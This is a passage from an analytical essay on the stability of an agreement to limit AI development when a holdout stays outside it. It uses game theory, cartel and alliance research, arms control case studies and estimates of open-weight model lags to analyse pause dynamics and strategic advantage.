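Other conditions can stop the unraveling. If the end could come in any period but nobody knows which, the players have no known last period to reason back from, and the condition with β applies again. Cooperation can also last until close to a known end if each player thinks there is a small chance that the other will always reciprocate cooperation, because each then has reason to appear to be that kind of player. If partners will still need each other after the end date, perhaps for trade or defence, the threat of losing that relationship can discourage defection in the final period.

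People in experiments do not behave as strict backward induction predicts. Under that reasoning, everyone should defect from the first round, whatever the details of the game. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) combines earlier experiments with a new one and finds that those details significantly affect how much people cooperate at the start. It also describes the earlier evidence on whether cooperation declines with experience as inconclusive. A known end date therefore endangers an agreement but need not destroy cooperation immediately.

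### What cartels show about good and bad times

Cartels face a similar problem. Their members keep prices high without a legally enforceable contract. Any firm can take the other firms' customers by cutting its price slightly, but it risks starting a price war and losing its share of future profits.

In the model in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1984), collusion is hardest to sustain during booms. Demand varies at random from one period to the next, so a boom today doesn't help predict demand tomorrow. Cheating pays more during a boom because there are more sales to capture, while the expected punishment stays the same. The cartel therefore does best to lower its own price during the boom, which reduces the gain from undercutting it. As evidence, Rotemberg and Saloner point to price wars among American railroads in the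 1880s and car makers in the 1950s, which broke out when demand was high.

An AI agreement could do something similar by loosening its limits when the temptation to leave is high. In the example with a 15% chance of ending, the future is worth about 4.2 times v, and a gain of 5 breaks the agreement. If looser limits reduced the gain from 5 to 4, the agreement would survive as long as cooperation was still worth about 0.96 per period. If they also cut the value of cooperation by a fifth, the agreement would still break.

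Their model also limits how many firms can collude, because a firm that cheats takes customers from all the others. With constant demand and a discount factor of 0.95, up to 20 firms can sustain the monopoly price. If there is also a 15% chance each period that the market will disappear, the limit falls to five.

A party watching a holdout rise is more like a firm facing falling demand. In *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior*, Haltiwanger and Harrington (1991) assume that firms can foresee the business cycle. The gain from cheating is greatest in a boom, but collusion is hardest to sustain during a recession, because a price war then sacrifices less future profit.

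Consider two firms that each earn 10 this period. Either could take the other's 10 by cutting its price, and both have a discount factor of 0.5. If profits stay constant, future profits from collusion are worth 10 to each firm today, so collusion just holds. If profits grow by 10% each period, they are worth 12.2, and neither firm wants to cheat. If profits shrink by 10% each period, they are worth only 8.2, and both firms want to cheat. An expected 10% decline in profits each period has the same effect on a firm's decision today as a 10% chance each period that the market will disappear.

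Powell finds a related pattern in war. In a version of his model where the size of the prize varies, fighting is more likely when the current prize is small, because the rising side then has less to offer the declining side as compensation. His mechanism depends on how hard it is to compensate the declining side today instead of on the value of future cooperation.

The cartel result depends on what happens after a breakdown, because a firm that cheats loses the difference between its future profits inside the cartel and its profits during the punishment. *Collusion with Capacity Constraints over the Business Cycle* (Fabra 2003) shows that the effect reverses, making collusion harder in booms, if each firm can produce only a small amount. During a boom, the other firms are already selling all they can make, so they lack the spare capacity to punish a cheat that they would have in a recession.

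The same qualification applies to an AI agreement. A rising holdout may reduce the value of both staying in the agreement and leaving it. If staying was worth 3 per period and leaving was worth 2, and the holdout's progress takes 1 from each, staying is still worth 1 more. The holdout's progress pushes members out only if it harms them more while they are restrained than it would if they were free to build. Fabra's result also suggests that partners who have given up most of their capacity to build will find it hard to punish one another for defecting, at least until they rebuild it.

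### The value of waiting

A party that leaves because of a forecast may find that the forecast was wrong. By then its partner may have left as well, and the two may be unable to restore the agreement. If the party waits, it can leave later, once it knows more.

Suppose the holdout may have found a much faster way to build AI. The method has a 40% chance of working, and everyone will know next period whether it does. For the party, staying in the agreement for good is worth 10 more than leaving now if the method fails, and 20 less if it works. If the party had to choose now between leaving and staying for good, it should leave, because the expected value of staying, relative to leaving now, is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.

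The party can also wait one period and leave only if the method works. If it loses ground worth 2 by leaving late, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 2 = 5.2. Waiting is better than leaving at once unless the chance that the method works is above 83%. That threshold falls to 50% for a loss of 10 and to 33% for a loss of 20, at which point leaving late is no better than never leaving. The case for waiting is therefore strong only while the party can still recover after learning that the method works. Long notice periods and slow rebuilding weaken that case.

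Uncertainty also appears to have made war less common than the standard models imply. Those models assume that states foresee power shifts, while *Peaceful Uncertainty* assumes that states estimate them from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause war in this second model, but less often, and tests on power shifts and wars between states support the model. How well the result applies to AI is less clear. If progress accelerates sharply, estimates based on past capabilities will be too low, and a party that relies on them may wait too long to leave. A party that knows this may give past data less weight and leave sooner.

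A party can also prepare for bad news without leaving. Yoder's *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that doesn't know whether a rising state's interests conflict with its own. The declining state can learn more about the rising state's intentions by containing it to a limited degree, short of war. An AI agreement might let a member keep trained staff and idle chips so that it could rebuild quickly. Leaving late would then do the member less harm, so waiting would be safer. But a sudden departure would also be easier, which could worry the partner. Learning that a holdout means well would still not solve the commitment problem.

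### Leaders who look only a few years ahead

Many leaders give little weight to what a rival will be able to do in twenty years. David Edelstein, a political scientist at Georgetown University, argues in his book *Over the Horizon* that this helps explain why declining states often cooperate with rising ones. In Georgetown College's *Summer Reading* interview (2018), he says that theory had led him to expect conflict, but he found a lot of cooperation early in past power transitions.

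He calls the choice a "now-or-later dilemma", in which a declining state can take on the burden of constraining its rival now or put it off. Writing about the 1920s for The Page 99 Test (2017), he attributes the unexpected cooperation between Britain and Germany partly to Britain putting its immediate economic problems ahead of the possible long-term threat from Germany. In Texas National Security Review's *The Persistence of Great Power Politics*, he gives a similar account of cooperation between the United States and China. Washington concentrated on other short-term threats while Beijing waited patiently for its power to grow. The cooperation weakened when China became more assertive in the South China Sea and American officials focused more on its long-term intentions.

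The timing model gives the same result. A lower discount factor reduces the present value of a lasting loss of position. A loss of 1 in every later period has a present value of 19 at a discount factor of 0.95, but only 9 at 0.9. At 0.9, the ground lost in the first period therefore has a present value of about 0.21 instead of 0.45. If that value doubles every two periods, the party leaves after five periods instead of three.

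But impatience makes it harder for the two partners to trust each other. In the example with a 10% chance of ending, a partner gains 5 from defecting. The agreement holds at a discount factor of 0.95, because the future is worth 5.9, but breaks at 0.9, because the future is worth only 4.3. A short-sighted government may therefore be slow to leave because of the holdout but quick to cheat its partner. This assumes that cheating pays off immediately. If its main benefit is a stronger position years later, an impatient government will discount that benefit too.

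Edelstein's argument is difficult to test. In *David M. Edelstein, Over The Horizon*, a Modern War Institute review of the book, the political scientist Albert Wolf objects that it gives no way to measure leaders' time horizons. Without a separate measure, it is too easy to infer a short horizon from the cooperation that the horizon is supposed to explain. Edelstein also leaves open whether a time horizon belongs to a state or to its leader. This matters if an agreement has to outlast a change of government, since a new leader may take a distant threat more seriously than the one who signed.

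A leader's focus on the near future also protects an agreement only while the danger is distant. A leader who ignores what a rival may do in twenty years may still respond to a forecast that the rival will gain a decisive advantage within two.

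## What have states done when a rival's power was rising?

According to the theory, a state will sometimes fight or leave an agreement before an expected power shift. This is hard to test because most data record how strong states were, while the prediction depends on how strong their leaders expected them to become. And if a preventive war succeeds, the shift it prevented never appears in the data.

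### Do expected power shifts lead to war?

Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, built a statistical model of states' future power to stand in for leaders' expectations. They found that when a state's expected chance of winning a future war rises, the other state in the pair becomes more likely to start a war against it. Fearon and Powell predict this, including which side attacks. The main weakness is that a statistical forecast captures what a well-informed observer could have expected, and leaders may have expected something else. The result also shows the direction of the effect but no threshold, so it can't confirm that war starts at the point the formulas predict.

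Shifts large enough to meet Powell's condition may be uncommon. Monteiro and Debs call large and rapid economic shifts "exceedingly rare". If so, the theory predicts peace in most historical cases.

The same difficulty affects evidence about declining great powers. *Graceful Decline?* (MacDonald and Parent 2011) examines 18 cases since 1870 in which a great power fell in the ranking of great powers by economic size. In at least 11 cases, and perhaps as many as 15, the declining state retrenched, meaning it cut military spending or foreign commitments. This counts against the idea that decline usually leads to war. But a country can drop a place through a change too small for the theory to predict war. Retrenchment also doesn't show that a state stayed in its agreements, since cutting foreign commitments may mean leaving some.

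New weapons can shift power faster than economic growth can. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, studied when states attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another country's nuclear programme between 1941 and 2000. States were more likely to do so if they had fought the other country before, if it was highly autocratic, and if the two had conflicting foreign policies. The theory of commitment problems doesn't require a hostile rival, but states seem to care a lot about who is rising. Few attacks took place, though, and several happened during wars that had begun for other reasons.

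Preemptive wars are rarer still. Reiter (1995), in *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth*, counted only three among 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War and the Arab–Israeli war of 1967. The count depends on how the researcher interprets leaders' motives, and Fearon would dispute the first of the three. The low number may also be a poor guide to how often states leave agreements early. A state loses much less by leaving an agreement first than by starting a war, so fear that a partner will leave could trigger exits even though fear of attack seldom triggers wars.

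Sometimes the side that gains from a shift in power compensates the declining side in advance, which gives the declining side less need to act early. In 1990 the Soviet Union was already in decline, and German unification would bring the former East Germany into NATO. Negotiators offered the Soviet Union concessions, including substantial loans, and it acquiesced. The concessions could work because the Soviet Union did not have to rely only on promises about how NATO would behave once NATO was stronger.

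### What happens to alliances when power changes?

The largest body of data on when states break agreements comes from alliances, which are written promises to cooperate militarily, usually in a war or crisis. Researchers can check whether states kept these promises.

Estimates of how often states keep their alliance promises in war vary widely. Earlier studies found that alliance partners joined each other's wars only about 25% of the time. *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (Leeds, Long and Mitchell, 2000) pointed out that many treaties promise help only in certain circumstances. A state that promised help against one enemy hasn't broken its word if it stays out of a war with another. When researchers compared behaviour with what the treaties required, the figure rose to about 75%. But *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, 2018) extended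 the data to 2003 and found a rate of only 50%, with a sharp difference between earlier and later years.

In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, Leeds (2003) used data on alliances between 1816 and 1944 to examine which promises failed. Changes after signing in a state's power or in how it made policy strongly predicted failure. Major powers and non-democracies were also more likely to break their promises, which she attributes to the milder consequences they face. Her data cover only promises tested by war, so they leave out alliances that ended quietly beforehand.

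In *Premature Alliance Termination*, Leeds and Savun (2006) followed 304 alliances between pairs of states, formed between 1816 and 1989, until 2001. Members broke 105 of them and replaced 75 with agreements that carried different obligations. Leeds and Savun call both outcomes, which make up 59% of the sample, premature. The other alliances expired on schedule, ended because a member lost its independence, were still running, or had been succeeded by an agreement with the same main obligations.

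Their measure of power is each state's share of the whole world's capabilities. They count a significant change if either member's share has risen or fallen by more than 10% since signing. They then estimate how much this and other changes raise the risk that an alliance ends prematurely, given that it has survived so far:

| Change | Increase in the risk of premature ending |
| --- | --- |
| Either member's power has changed by more than 10% since signing | 88% |
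| Either member's political institutions have changed since signing | 53% |
| The outside threat to either member has fallen by more than 30% since signing | 62% |
| Either member forms a new alliance with an outside state | 226% |

If an alliance normally has a 5% chance of ending prematurely each year, its chance of lasting ten years is about 60%. If that yearly risk rises by 88%, to 9.4%, the chance of lasting ten years drops to about 37%.

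The last figure in the table probably overstates the effect of new partners, as Leeds and Savun acknowledge, because some states look for a new ally after deciding to drop the old one. The result for falling threats loses statistical significance at cut-offs other than 30%, but the result for power held at every cut-off Leeds and Savun tried, from 5% to 30%.

A change in power makes members about 2.5 times as likely to break an alliance early, but has no clear effect on the chance that they end it early by agreeing new terms. If bargaining worked smoothly, one would expect members to usually respond to a change in power by agreeing new terms. The result therefore fits the idea that something prevents members from adjusting their deals. It does not show that the obstacle is a commitment problem, since a member that has grown stronger may no longer need its ally.

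A more serious problem with using these results as evidence about early exit is that Leeds and Savun measure changes in power that have already happened. A party that exits early leaves before the change happens, so their data would show an alliance that ended without any change in power. If early exit were common, the 88% figure would understate how much power shifts matter. A forecast of power, like the one Bell and Johnson built for war, would be a better test.

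Peace settlements resemble limits on a technology more closely than most alliances do, because the parties promise to refrain from something. In *The Precarious Nature of Peace*, Werner (1999) found that peace after wars between states was more likely to fail when the former enemies' relative capabilities had changed since the settlement, which gave one of them a reason to seek better terms. Her measure also records changes that have already happened, and it concerns two former enemies with no third party. Leeds and Savun, whose study of early endings is the largest, leave out pure nonaggression pacts, the type of pact closest to a promise of restraint. They argue that these pacts involve no active coordination and that their survival probably depends on whatever makes peace last.

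Some features of an alliance seem to protect it. Leeds and Savun found that the risk of violation was 62% lower when the treaty also covered non-military cooperation, such as trade. Treaties with a fixed term were much more likely to end in renegotiation but no more likely to end in violation. Formal ratification had no significant effect on violations. Alliances that required close military coordination in peacetime had about twice the risk of violation, the opposite of what Leeds and Savun expected. States may design treaties differently when they already distrust each other, so these differences don't show the effect of adding a clause.

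Democracies had a 55% lower risk of violation in the same study. However, *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners*, a paper from the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, argues that strategic circumstances and opportunities to renege explain reliability better than domestic institutions do. If this is right, a democratic partner would be no more reliable than any other partner facing the same temptation.

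### Why states rarely agree to limit arms

An agreement to limit AI would resemble arms control more than an alliance, but there are far fewer arms control agreements than alliances to study. Vaynman's book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) catalogues about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only slightly more than the number of wars between states. Their rarity is puzzling in the same way that war is, because limiting both sides' weapons would save both of them money.

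In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) attribute the rarity of arms control to a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspections have to reveal enough to catch cheating, but they may also reveal weaknesses that the other side could exploit. Coe and Vaynman argue that fear of cheating is an incomplete explanation, because a state can let inspectors in and prove that it is complying.

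Their model has two states, one that might arm in secret and one that monitors it. The first state will comply if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

δ is the discount factor. A secret attempt to arm costs k and succeeds within one period with probability λ. If it fails, the other state detects it with probability τ. S is the surplus that the deal creates, which the monitoring state can use to reward compliance. G is how much better off a cheating state would be if it armed successfully than if it were caught. The left side is the reward the cheating state can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. Success counts as exposure because a newly armed state reveals its weapons to get better terms.

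Some invented numbers show how much monitoring a deal needs. Let δ be 0.99, so the stream of prizes is again worth 100. Without a deal, the monitoring state gets 50, the other state gets 40, and conflict wastes 10, so S is 10. New weapons would raise the other state's value from 40 to 70, so G is 30, and k is 0.2. If a secret attempt has a 10% chance of success per period, the deal holds as long as the chance of detecting a failed attempt is at least 20%. If the chance of success is 20%, the required chance of detection rises to 47%.

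Spies and satellites may be good enough to reach that level. If they aren't, the deal needs inspections, which add a second condition. The inspected state could shut the inspectors out and arm openly. In the example with a 10% chance of success, this period's prize and the value of that option total about 43.4 out of 100. That leaves only 56.6 to reward the monitoring state for keeping the deal, which is equivalent to about 57.2 next period. The deal collapses if the inspectors learn so much that attacking would be worth more than this to the monitoring state. Inspections therefore create their own commitment problem, because the monitoring state can't promise to ignore what it has learned.

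In the model, a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed only whether a state was arming, however tempting cheating was and however slowly the other side could respond. With perfect monitoring, the other side would detect cheating as soon as it would have detected open arming without a deal, so signing would leave it no worse off. This result applies only to states that have accepted the limits.

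#### Iraq after 1991

Coe and Vaynman test the argument in three settings. In the first, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It had concealed much of its earlier work, and investigators learned about important parts of it only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute. American intelligence therefore couldn't be reassured by a lack of evidence.

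Only very intrusive inspections could have settled whether Iraq was hiding weapons. But the United States was also trying to help Iraqis overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Saddam lived in palaces large enough to hide weapons work, and the office responsible for hiding the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. On captured recordings, Iraqi officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime, and most of the visits they obstructed were to sites like the palaces. American leaders took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, which led to a preventive war in 2003 that proved to be mistaken.

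Coe and Vaynman conclude that, without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted inspections and there would have been no war. The recordings are good evidence of why Iraq obstructed inspections, but the claim about the war is more speculative because it assumes that full access would have satisfied the American government. Other scholars doubt that inspectors could ever have proved that Iraq had no programme.

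#### The great powers between the world wars

The second case helps explain why the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and reporters could spot a violation long before it mattered. The Washington and London naval treaties therefore needed no inspections.

Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, and conscription could quickly turn civilians into soldiers. Inspections could have dealt with this, and both British and French officials thought that supervision of Germany after the First World War had worked. But Britain did not want inspectors to see how few supplies it had. If France learned about what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", it might stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. The United States worried that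 Japan would learn too much about American defences in the Philippines.

In theory, the powers could have made violations easy to see by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, but at enormous cost to their economies. Any technology with both civilian and military uses raises a similar choice between a narrow limit that is hard to check and a broad one that is economically costly.

#### The superpowers

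The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze in 1964 but reached a similar agreement in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks a few years later. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which let each side count the other's missile silos without inspections.

Satellites could not reliably track the smaller mobile missiles covered by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States asked for inspections "anytime anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided that they couldn't accept their own proposal because it would expose stealth technology and other secrets. In the second round, the United States proposed inspecting a single production facility, using a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving the plant was banned without revealing details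 of other missiles. Soviet leaders had also come to think that their generals resisted inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The two sides then reached a deal that would miss some violations but catch enough of them.

The comparison between the two rounds is the strongest evidence in the article because the weapons and the two countries stayed the same while the inspection plan changed. But Soviet leadership changed too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the inspection plan. Documents can show that officials worried about exposure, but not how much that worry mattered compared with domestic politics or a wish for superiority. The three arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, but Coe and Vaynman do not show how much of that spending a deal would have saved.

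### Can political upheaval help?

Vaynman argues that uncertainty about an adversary can make an agreement more likely. She focuses on domestic political upheaval, such as a new leader or public unrest, which makes other states less sure of their earlier judgement of the adversary.

To see why monitoring might help, suppose a state gains 2 from mutual restraint if its rival complies and loses 3 if the rival cheats. Monitoring subtracts 0.4 but reduces the loss from cheating to 1. Having no restraint is worth 0.

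| Chance that the rival complies | Informal restraint | Formal deal with monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 50% | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| 10% | −2.5 | −1.1 |

A state that is almost sure its rival will cheat refuses any deal. If upheaval raises the chance of compliance from 10% to 50%, a monitored deal becomes slightly better than no deal. Vaynman calls this risking. She also expects states that used to trust each other to respond to new doubts by writing down their informal arrangements and exchanging some information, which she calls hedging. Monitoring is usually light in hedging because the states still have some trust in each other.

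The INF talks fit this account. In 1987, American officials were arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders intended to cooperate, while Gorbachev's advisers were trying to work out what the Iran–Contra scandal and the Republican defeat in the 1986 elections meant for Reagan's policies. The two sides signed the treaty despite their uncertainty about each other.

This argument is about why states sign agreements, and upheaval may have the opposite effect once an agreement exists. The 53% increase in risk that Leeds and Savun report comes from changes in domestic political institutions, which are one form of upheaval. A new government may accept a deal that its predecessor would have refused, but it may also drop existing agreements.

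### The agreements that nobody signed

All these studies of broken agreements share a selection problem. States have little reason to negotiate an agreement they expect to collapse, so the agreements most exposed to power shifts may be missing from the data. Similarly, Leeds argues that leaders tend to form alliances they expect to keep, because forming one is burdensome.

Suppose states could sign 100 agreements, half of which face a future power shift. If they signed all 100, 80% of the agreements facing a shift would fail, compared with 20% of the others. A shift would therefore raise the failure rate by 60 percentage points.

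Now suppose that negotiators can see most of the shifts coming. They sign all 50 of the safer agreements but only 10 of those exposed to a power shift, the ones where they have unusually strong reasons to cooperate. Four of these 10 fail, and so do 10 of the other 50. A researcher who looks only at signed agreements would find that a power shift raises the failure rate by 20 points instead of 60, and that the overall failure rate is 23% instead of 50%.

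Selection can also make agreements look less safe. States may choose elaborate treaties where they expect trouble, which could explain why alliances with close peacetime coordination failed more often. But where negotiators can foresee a power shift and are free to walk away, selection should hide failures.

Evidence about war has a similar gap. A state may decide not to build a new weapon if it expects that doing so would provoke an attack, and a state that can compensate its rival, as the negotiators did in 1990, may avoid war. The power shifts that remain in the data are therefore more likely to be those that nobody feared enough to prevent or offset with compensation.

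Coe and Vaynman partly avoid the problem because they also study negotiations that failed. Leeds and Savun don't, and their reasoning assumes that leaders' expectations at signing are right on average. If so, many alliances that ended early did so because of changes their members had not expected. Leeds and Savun's results would then describe how states react to surprises better than how they behave when everyone can see a rival's rise from the day of signing. If states signed an AI agreement expecting a holdout to advance quickly, it would be a kind of agreement that is mostly missing from the data.

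### Leaving because of an outsider

Almost none of this evidence concerns a state that left an agreement because a non-member was getting stronger. The studies of preventive war compare pairs of rivals, and Werner studies former enemies. Coe and Vaynman explain which limits states accept, and mention the end of the interwar naval limits only in passing. They attribute it to political changes in Germany and Japan, both of which had accepted limits.

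Leeds and Savun come closest to answering this question. They measure power as a share of the world total, so a member's share can fall because an outsider has grown. If a state starts with 10% of world capabilities and the total grows by 12% while its own capabilities stay the same, its share falls to about 8.9%, which is enough for them to count it as a significant change. But their results combine such cases with those in which the member itself grew weaker or stronger, so they don't show how much the outsider mattered.

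They also measure outside threats directly, by adding up the capabilities of neighbours and major powers that are not allies and have dissimilar foreign policies. They test only whether a falling threat ends alliances. In any case, we could learn little about an AI agreement from the effect of a rising threat on alliances, because a stronger outsider gives allies more reason to stay together but puts members of an agreement to limit a technology at a greater disadvantage, since each has given up part of its means of keeping up.

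A few arms control agreements offer more direct evidence. When the United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, it cited Russian violations, but American officials also complained that China had never joined and was free to build the missiles that the treaty banned. It is hard to tell from this case whether the United States would have left over China's missiles alone if Russia had complied. An AI agreement could also face both a distrusted partner and an outsider that the agreement doesn't restrain.

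## How quickly could AI shift power toward those outside an agreement?

How fast an outsider could gain on the members of an AI agreement depends on how quickly AI improves, how far behind the outsider starts, and how much of its progress relies on the members' work. Researchers have measured the first two, at least roughly. It is much less clear how much power a state or company would gain over others by having better AI.

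### How fast AI is improving

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the software tasks they can complete, counted in the time a human expert would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* estimated that this horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* gives a doubling time of about four months.

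The choice of doubling time matters a lot. Over a year, the time horizon grows about threefold if it doubles every seven months, eightfold if every four months, and seventeenfold if every 89 days. METR also considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models have reached that length. A model that can handle tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as useful to an army or a company.

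### How far behind the followers are

The closest available proxy for a gap between an agreement's members and those outside it is the gap between closed models and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. American companies make most of the leading closed models, and many of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that since January the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by four months on average. For each day, Epoch calculated how long it had been since the leading model was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. An open-weight model can pass this test with a slightly lower score, and when Epoch required a strictly higher one, the lag rose to six months. The average difference in scores between open and closed models was about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and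 GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

These estimates may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones, and leading companies don't always release their best models. In *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026. On a public test of software engineering, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 90%. On a test that CAISI had kept private, the scores were 42% and 80%. The two tests had different tasks, so tuning may not fully explain the wider gap. Overall, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as GPT-5.2, a model six months older. CAISI had earlier put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the US frontier, according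 to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best models from four months earlier. It got as far as a model almost seven months older in a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. But the models that GLM-5.2 matched came out before a large jump in cyber ability in April 2026, and AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat that jump.

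More recent estimates of the gap are at least as large. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months for cyber and a September estimate of about seven months for reasoning about furniture assembly from photos. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. The methods differ, so these estimates don't show that the gap has widened since the summer.

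However, The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence found the best Chinese models trailing their American rivals by only 3% on benchmark scores, down from 15% earlier in 2026. On a different index that Tom's Hardware cites, the leading Chinese model scored 47 and the leading American one 65, a difference of 28%. These percentages depend on which questions a test includes and how close the scores are to the maximum, so they give little indication of how many months separate the two sides.

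### The arithmetic of a pause

Suppose the leading developers agree to stop, and followers four months behind them keep their pace. The followers catch up after four months and are eight months ahead after twelve. If time horizons double every four months, theirs is then four times as long as the leaders'.

More generally, suppose the followers start L months behind and advance at r times the leaders' pre-pause pace. If the leaders pause for T months, the followers end up rT − L months ahead, or behind if the result is negative.

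| Starting lag | Draw level at full pace | After 12 months at full pace | Draw level at half pace | After 12 months at half pace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 months | 4 months | 8 months ahead | 8 months | 2 months ahead |
| 7 months | 7 months | 5 months ahead | 14 months | 1 month behind |
| 9 months | 9 months | 3 months ahead | 18 months | 3 months behind |

Followers may well slow down once the leaders stop, because they learn partly from the leaders' models. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. Chinese developers are widely believed to have relied on this, though several deny it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the uneven results of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that fell far short of the American leaders at exploiting software flaws.

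During a pause, followers could keep learning from the leaders' existing models until they caught up, but after that they would have nobody to copy. If followers who started four months behind kept their full pace until they caught up and then slowed to half that pace, they would be four months (one doubling) ahead after a year instead of eight months (two doublings).

Followers also need chips. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that neither talent nor electricity would let China pull ahead during an American slowdown. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it doesn't have enough advanced chips and memory to use the extra power for computing. The United States has also tightened its rules on data centres elsewhere in Asia renting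 computing capacity to Chinese companies, and Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases as a result.

This constraint depends on policy and may weaken with time. A long pause would give Chinese manufacturers more time to improve their own chips. It could also leave companies bound by the agreement with chips they no longer needed, which a holdout might try to rent or buy.

Members fare much worse if the holdout is already ahead. A member that started four months behind the holdout and then stopped would be sixteen months behind after a year. At a four-month doubling time, the holdout's horizon would then be sixteen times as long as the member's. The holdout also need not be slowed by a lack of chips or of models to copy.

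Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that American companies' lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down. Followers who keep their full pace can close a four-month lead while the leaders halt for four months or work at half speed for eight. Qian objects that the policy of keeping a lead has no clear stopping point, because nobody Qian asked in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough.

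### Would better AI bring decisive power?

A holdout could have much better AI models than anyone else and still lack the power to make other states do what it wants. People disagree about whether, and how quickly, AI could give its holder a decisive strategic advantage.

One argument that AI could shift power quickly is that it may speed up AI research. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes the possibility that a small initial lead would compound into a much larger one. Suppose a developer's models become good enough to double the pace of its research, so that capability doubles every two months instead of four. If the leader reaches that level four months before its follower, the gap between them grows from one doubling to two by the time the follower reaches it. The follower is still only four months behind, but each month now contains more progress. *On Kimi K3*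 makes a similar observation about actual models. It guesses that the Chinese model is about six months behind, fewer than before, but adds that "the months are denser now". In the example above, a member of the agreement that had stopped development altogether would fall behind by six doublings a year instead of three.

Faster economic growth could be another source of power. If a holdout and a member started with economies of equal size, and AI let the holdout's grow by 20% a year while the member's grew by 3%, the holdout's would be about 17% larger after one year and more than twice as large after five. Growth this fast would be extraordinary, but it would still take years to change the balance of power.

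The strongest claim is that advanced AI would let its owner escape nuclear retaliation by locating an opponent's weapons, disabling the systems that control them or shooting down its missiles. Without that protection, even a much weaker nuclear state could inflict unacceptable damage on the AI's owner.

Fearon rejects this claim in his chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to work on the first attempt, with no way to test the whole plan beforehand. The defender could use decoys, move its forces at random and disconnect its control systems from outside networks. Even a perfect missile shield wouldn't stop a bomb smuggled into a city.

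Fearon also doubts that economic strength would matter as much as it once did. North Korea's economy is tiny next to that of the United States, China or South Korea, yet none of them can safely invade it, because it has nuclear weapons. Likewise, a holdout that grew very rich could not safely invade any member that had nuclear weapons.

His other objection is that even if an AI system designed an excellent weapon, people would still have to build factories, settle disputes between organisations and train forces to use it. These delays would give rivals time to respond.

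Fearon does allow that the first state to exploit AI on the battlefield might seize marginal territory. A state that could find and fix every weakness in its own networks while disabling its opponent's could make its conventional forces much stronger for a time, though he doesn't know whether this is realistic. Patell and Guest are also uncertain whether AI would give a state a decisive advantage, since the state would have to overcome several hard technical obstacles before it could tolerate retaliation.

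The nuclear argument applies to only some of the parties that might join an agreement. States without nuclear weapons or a reliable nuclear ally have no comparable guarantee. Private developers do not have one either, and they could lose customers, investors and staff to a competitor outside the agreement long before any government's survival was at risk.

### What a holdout could gain by delegating more

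A holdout could also gain by handing more work and decisions to AI that everyone already has. A member that had promised to keep people in charge of certain decisions would give up that gain even if its models were just as good.

Evidence from software so far suggests that much of the gain from AI is lost before the work is finished. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but releases by only 30%.

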